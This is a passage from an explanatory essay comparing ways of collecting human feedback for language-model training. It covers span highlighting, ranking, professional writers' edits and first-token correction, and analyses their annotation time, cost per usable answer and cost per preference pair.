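Developers get users' edits for free, but they usually have to pay annotators for feedback on particular kinds of answer. When annotators worked on single translated sentences, marking errors took about a fifth as long as correcting them. A chatbot's answer can take minutes to read and check, so the type of feedback may make less difference to the total time.

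### Highlighting what the model should rewrite

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to point out faults and had the model do the rewriting. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question twice, with the document in its prompt. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list (such as "It's too wordy") and chose the better answer.

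Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, using the annotator's reasons. An answer with five disliked passages therefore had six versions, from the original to one with all five revised. The average highlight was about 80 words long, so these edits were probably much larger than the one-word correction in the Everest example.

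The researchers built four kinds of preference pair from this material:

- ranked pairs: Llama's two original answers and the annotator's choice
- first edits: the original answer and the version with only the first disliked passage revised
- full rewrites: the original answer and the final version
- stepwise edits: each version and the one after it.

The researchers trained Llama on each kind of feedback with several losses and kept whichever loss did best on validation data. People made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new questions, and an AI judge made 2,898 on 138 questions. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters. The 95% intervals give the plausible range for the difference between each model's rating and the best model's.

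| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from best | Elo, AI judge | Difference from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| SFT on final versions | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
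| Stepwise edits, sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 | – |

If two models have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected share of comparisons that the first one wins is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ranked pairs means that people would prefer the stepwise model's answer about 73% of the time. The interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to preference rates of 51% to 81%. The human judgments therefore barely establish that stepwise edits beat ranked pairs, but the AI judge's much larger sample supports the same conclusion. Neither the human judges nor the AI judge found a clear difference between stepwise edits and full rewrites.

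With 9% more annotation time, Elo rose from 1465, the score for ranked pairs, to 1634. According to a footnote in the paper, it rose from 1612, but that is the score for full rewrites, which need the same highlights.

The comparison still isn't quite a test of edit pairs against ranked pairs. Both texts in a ranked pair were ordinary samples from Llama, whereas the revised texts drew on a person's criticism and a further look at the source document. The models trained on edits also started from the SFT model, while the one trained on ranked pairs started from the original model. That probably mattered little, since SFT left the score almost unchanged. The number of ranked pairs is also unclear. The paper lists 277, but it also reports 277 annotated answers, which would make only about 139 pairs.

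A more serious gap is that CH-Wang and colleagues didn't have Llama revise its answers without highlights, an experiment they leave for later. Some of the improvement may come from letting the model try again.

#### When DPO broke down

Training with DPO on stepwise edits sometimes led to what the researchers call "catastrophic degeneration". They note that others have traced such failures on very similar texts to likelihood displacement. On validation data, APO-down, one of the anchored losses, did best for every kind of edit, while DPO did best for ranked pairs. A team that tried only DPO could easily have concluded that the edits were useless for training.

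The researchers also suspect that some intermediate versions were worse than the originals. An answer with two passages rewritten and three left alone may be inconsistent in style or purpose, but it would still count as an improvement in a stepwise pair.

#### Agreement

All four annotators worked on 100 of the items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't disagreement, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, and they might accept each other's highlights on seeing them. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't show annotators each other's highlights to test it.

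### How much time highlighting adds

Annotators took 455 seconds to compare and highlight a pair of answers, and 419 seconds to compare them without highlighting. The researchers dropped unusually long or short times to limit the effect of breaks. They attribute the small difference to the difficulty of the comparison, since an annotator has to read a hard question and two long answers before doing anything else.

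Even so, 36 seconds seems too little. A pair of answers had about ten highlights, each with nearly four ticked reasons, which leaves about 3.5 seconds to mark each highlight and tick its reasons. Perhaps highlighting sped up the final choice, because the annotators had already noted the faults. The paper doesn't report whether the two times came from the same people or the same answers.

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) timed four people as they decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without highlighting the evidence. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of them and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. CH-Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that giving reasons adds little work, but these times suggest it adds more.

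Spoken explanations take longer still. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot answers and then explained their reasons aloud. The explanations took about five times as long as the judgments.

| Study | Judgment alone | Extra time for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues, two long answers | 419 s | 36 s |
| Zaidan and colleagues, one film review | 28–104 s | 34–145 s |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, spoken reasons | 56–57 s | 275–309 s |

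The percentages in these studies differ partly because the judgments took very different amounts of time. In the film-review study, each highlight added roughly 5 to 13 seconds. At that rate, ten highlights would add between one and just over two minutes to a 419-second comparison, or 13% to 32%. Highlighting long answers would still take relatively little extra time, though more than 9%.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), marking the errors in an answer and comparing answers each took about 6 minutes per question, while writing a good answer took about 15. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used summaries short enough to read in seconds. Annotators took about 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 to describe a summary's most important fault in their own words, and 196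 to write an ideal summary, so describing the fault saved hardly any time over writing.

### Professional writers' edits

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that direct editing is too demanding to scale. Their examples come from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), in which eighteen professional writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits and gave each one a category, such as cliché or purple prose.

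A batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours and paid $100, or roughly seven minutes and $4 per paragraph. Each paragraph was about 205 words long, and the work included assigning the categories and two quality scores. Seven minutes is close to the time annotators spent comparing two of Llama's long answers, but the texts and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

The writers often agreed on where a problem was but not on how to fix it. One paragraph had the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer cut it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with an image of numbers racing to an "unseemly height", and a third deleted it. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. Because the writers edited so differently, a model trained on their edits would learn a mixture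 of their tastes.

Ranking was also difficult. In a pilot, ranking four versions of a paragraph proved too hard, particularly separating second place from third, so the researchers reduced the number to three. Twelve of the writers returned to rank versions of paragraphs they had not seen before. They put the human-edited version first 65% of the time and the unedited one last 60% of the time.

The third version was an AI edit, which gives some evidence about the experiment that the study of highlights did not include. For 100 paragraphs, a model rewrote passages that a writer had chosen to edit. For another 100, it chose the passages itself. Both kinds of edit had an average rank of 1.99, so having a writer locate the problems made no measurable difference. However, the model's prompt included examples of writers' edits, and clichés may be easier to find than misreadings of a research paper.

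Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used an expanded collection of 1,282 edited paragraphs to train models that score writing. One of their methods treated each edited paragraph as better than its original, and another used the writers' quality scores. The best of these models, which combined both methods, matched human judges' choices in 74.3% of comparisons, averaged over five datasets, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 60.5% for a scoring model built for general chat answers.

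Accuracy varied widely around this average. The trained model was right 99.8% of the time on a dataset that pairs human and AI text, where a program for detecting AI writing scored 100%. On ordinary users' choices between chatbot answers, the trained model scored 51.0%, barely better than guessing. The edits seem to have taught it what professional writers dislike in AI prose, but little about what other readers want.

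To test the scores, the researchers paid nine professional writers $100 each to rank ten sets of three texts, or $10 per ranking, compared with $4 per edited paragraph in the earlier work. These figures give no reason to assume that expert rankings cost less than expert edits, though pay doesn't measure time. Neither study trained a model on rankings of the same paragraphs, so we can't tell from them whether rankings or edits would have taught it more.

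### Correcting the first wrong token

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, from the Chinese AI company StepFun, that combines editing with generation. An annotator reads an answer until the first inappropriate token and clicks on it. The tool shows the model's 20 most likely alternatives, and the annotator picks one or types something else. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there. In the Everest example, the annotator would click on "1954" and choose "1953", and the model would rewrite the rest of the sentence.

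If an answer repeats a mistake, a post-editor has to find and fix every instance. With onPanda, the annotator corrects the first instance and the model rewrites the text after it, usually in line with the correction. But the model also rewrites text that was already good, and the annotator has to read the new version.

The researchers compared this method with post-editing and with ranking four answers. Three annotators worked on 21 requests to describe an image, using answers from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For each request, each annotator used a different method, and the order of the methods rotated. When ranking, the annotator also recorded whether the best answer was good enough for SFT. With the other two methods, annotators kept working until the answer was good enough.

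| | Ranking four answers | Post-editing | Correcting a token and continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time | 684.5 s | 711.1 s | 515.6 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 10 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Requests with a usable answer | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Comparisons won, AI judge | 28.6% | 54.8% | 66.7% |
| Change in perplexity | −0.8% | +36.3% | +0.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that onPanda cut the median time by 52% compared with post-editing. The mean, which determines a project's total cost, fell by only 27.5%. Ranking looks as fast as onPanda by the median but a third slower by the mean, because reviewing four long answers to a hard request could take a very long time.

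In StepFun's own use of the tool, the median session for images took 1.65 minutes, but the average was 8.3 minutes (25,596 sessions took 3,557 hours).

The workload scores are averages of three annotators' answers to a standard questionnaire. All three worked for StepFun, though none had developed onPanda. One complained that ranking meant holding "a very long context in mind". The methods also ran on three different programs, so onPanda's design could account for some of its advantage. Human judges preferred onPanda's answers to the post-edited ones in 54.8% of comparisons, close to an even split.

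#### Staying close to the model's own writing

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is calculated from the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$. Qwen's own answers had a perplexity of 1.171, or a typical probability of about 85% per token, while post-edited answers had a perplexity of 1.596, or about 63%. Answers made with onPanda were as predictable as the model's own, within the normal variation between samples.

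Post-editing therefore isn't necessarily close to on-policy, even though the editor starts with the model's text. But a few surprising words can raise perplexity a lot. If one token in 22 had a probability of 0.1%, that would produce the whole increase, even if the rest were as predictable as before. Some of the surprising words may be corrections the model needed. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good answers, since ranking had the lowest perplexity but nearly half of its requests had no usable answer.

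In StepFun's regular work with onPanda, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in accepted answers, while annotators chose 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on errors being rare. If a model goes wrong every few words, the annotator has to keep stopping it. Staying close to the model's own writing also helps less as training changes the model, much as Amazon's post-edits of an older translation system became less useful for a newer one.

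#### Agreement on the first error

Four people used onPanda to correct the same initial answers to 21 requests. Two of them chose the same token for their first correction 31% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random choices. Their first corrections were within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. When they corrected the same token, they chose the same replacement 69% of the time.

That is far more consistent than the highlights on Llama's answers, perhaps because "find the first error" is a narrower task than marking whatever one dislikes. Still, in many cases one annotator passes over a word that another would change.

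Models aren't yet a good substitute for the annotators. On a larger set, GPT-6 located the recorded first error in 24% of faulty answers and supplied the same correction in 16%, though agreement between people was also only 31%. GPT-6 accepted just 17% of the answers that annotators had approved, compared with 53% for GPT-5.5, so it would make many unnecessary corrections.

### The cost of a usable answer

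A developer who wants texts for SFT needs answers that are good enough to imitate. Ranking doesn't improve any of the answers, so the time spent on requests without a usable answer has to count towards the cost of the others. Dividing the mean time by the share of requests that produced a usable answer gives

$$\frac{684.5}{11/21} \approx 1{,}307 \text{ seconds}$$

for ranking, compared with 711 seconds for post-editing and 516 for onPanda. By this measure, ranking costs nearly twice as much as post-editing and two and a half times as much as onPanda.

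Using medians would reverse the order, with ranking at about 641 seconds and post-editing at about 681. The mean is the right figure for a budget, but with only 21 requests, a few very slow ones can change it considerably. The share of usable answers, 11 out of 21, is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 32% to 72%, so ranking could take anywhere from about 950 to 2,100 seconds per usable answer, even if the mean time is exactly right. Post-editing takes less time than even the low end of that range.

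The calculation depends heavily on how good the model already is. If every request had produced a usable answer, ranking would have taken 684.5 seconds, slightly less than post-editing. A team could also edit the best of the four answers when none was good enough, but the study didn't time that combination.

### The cost of a preference pair

Even a set of bad answers is useful for preference training if one is better than another. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, while a post-edit yields one unless the editor left the answer unchanged, which happened in one of the 21 requests. Each correction in onPanda produces a rejected version to pair with the accepted answer. The pair count for the highlighting study includes the annotator's choice between the two answers and one pair for each disliked passage.

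| Method | Time | Pairs | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 684.5 s | 6 | 114 s |
| Post-editing | 711.1 s | 0.95 | 747 s |
| Correcting a token and continuing | 515.6 s | 7.43 | 69 s |
| Comparing two answers | 419 s | 1 | 419 s |
| Comparing and highlighting | 455 s | 10.4 | 44 s |

The last two rows come from different people and tasks, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful. Post-editing seems very slow here at 711 seconds, but it also produces a usable answer.

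The larger problem is that these pairs don't all carry separate information, since the six from a ranking of four answers hold at most about 4.6 bits. If an annotator ranks the answers A, B, C and D, from best to worst, the differences between their hidden scores overlap:

$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C)$$

The three differences between neighbours determine all six. Counting only those three would double the ranking time to 228 seconds per pair. Each answer also appears in three pairs, so a mistake about one answer affects all three. If the annotator overlooks a serious error in A, each of A's pairs either favours A over a better answer or exaggerates A's lead.

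OpenAI ran into this when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each request, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the scoring model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one request together and averaging their losses:

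$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over each pair's winner $w$ and loser $l$. If the four scores start equal, each pair pushes its winner up by 0.5 and its loser down by 0.5. The pushes total +1.5 for A, +0.5 for B, −0.5 for C and −1.5 for D. Averaging divides these totals by six, so A gets one push of 0.25 instead of three separate pushes of 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging stops requests with many answers from dominating training.

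Pairs from edits overlap too, since those from one onPanda session usually share the same accepted answer. A fault in that answer affects every pair that uses it. Yang and colleagues did not train a model on any of their three kinds of data, so the 69 seconds and the 114 seconds don't show how much time a given improvement in a model would take.

In a chain of stepwise edits, each intermediate version is the better text in one pair and the worse text in the next. With three edits, and $g$ again standing for a text's log-ratio, the gaps that DPO tries to widen add up to

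$$[g(a_1) - g(a_0)] + [g(a_2) - g(a_1)] + [g(a_3) - g(a_2)] = g(a_3) - g(a_0)$$

At the start of training, DPO weights every pair equally, so if all three pairs were in the same batch, the intermediate versions would cancel out and the model would be pushed in the same direction as by a single pair of the original and the full rewrite. The cancellation becomes less exact as training goes on, and it doesn't apply in this form to APO-down, the loss that CH-Wang and colleagues used for their edits. Their results still suggest that the stepwise pairs overlap a good deal, since the human-judged score was 1620 with a sample of 277 pairs and 1634 with all 1,303.
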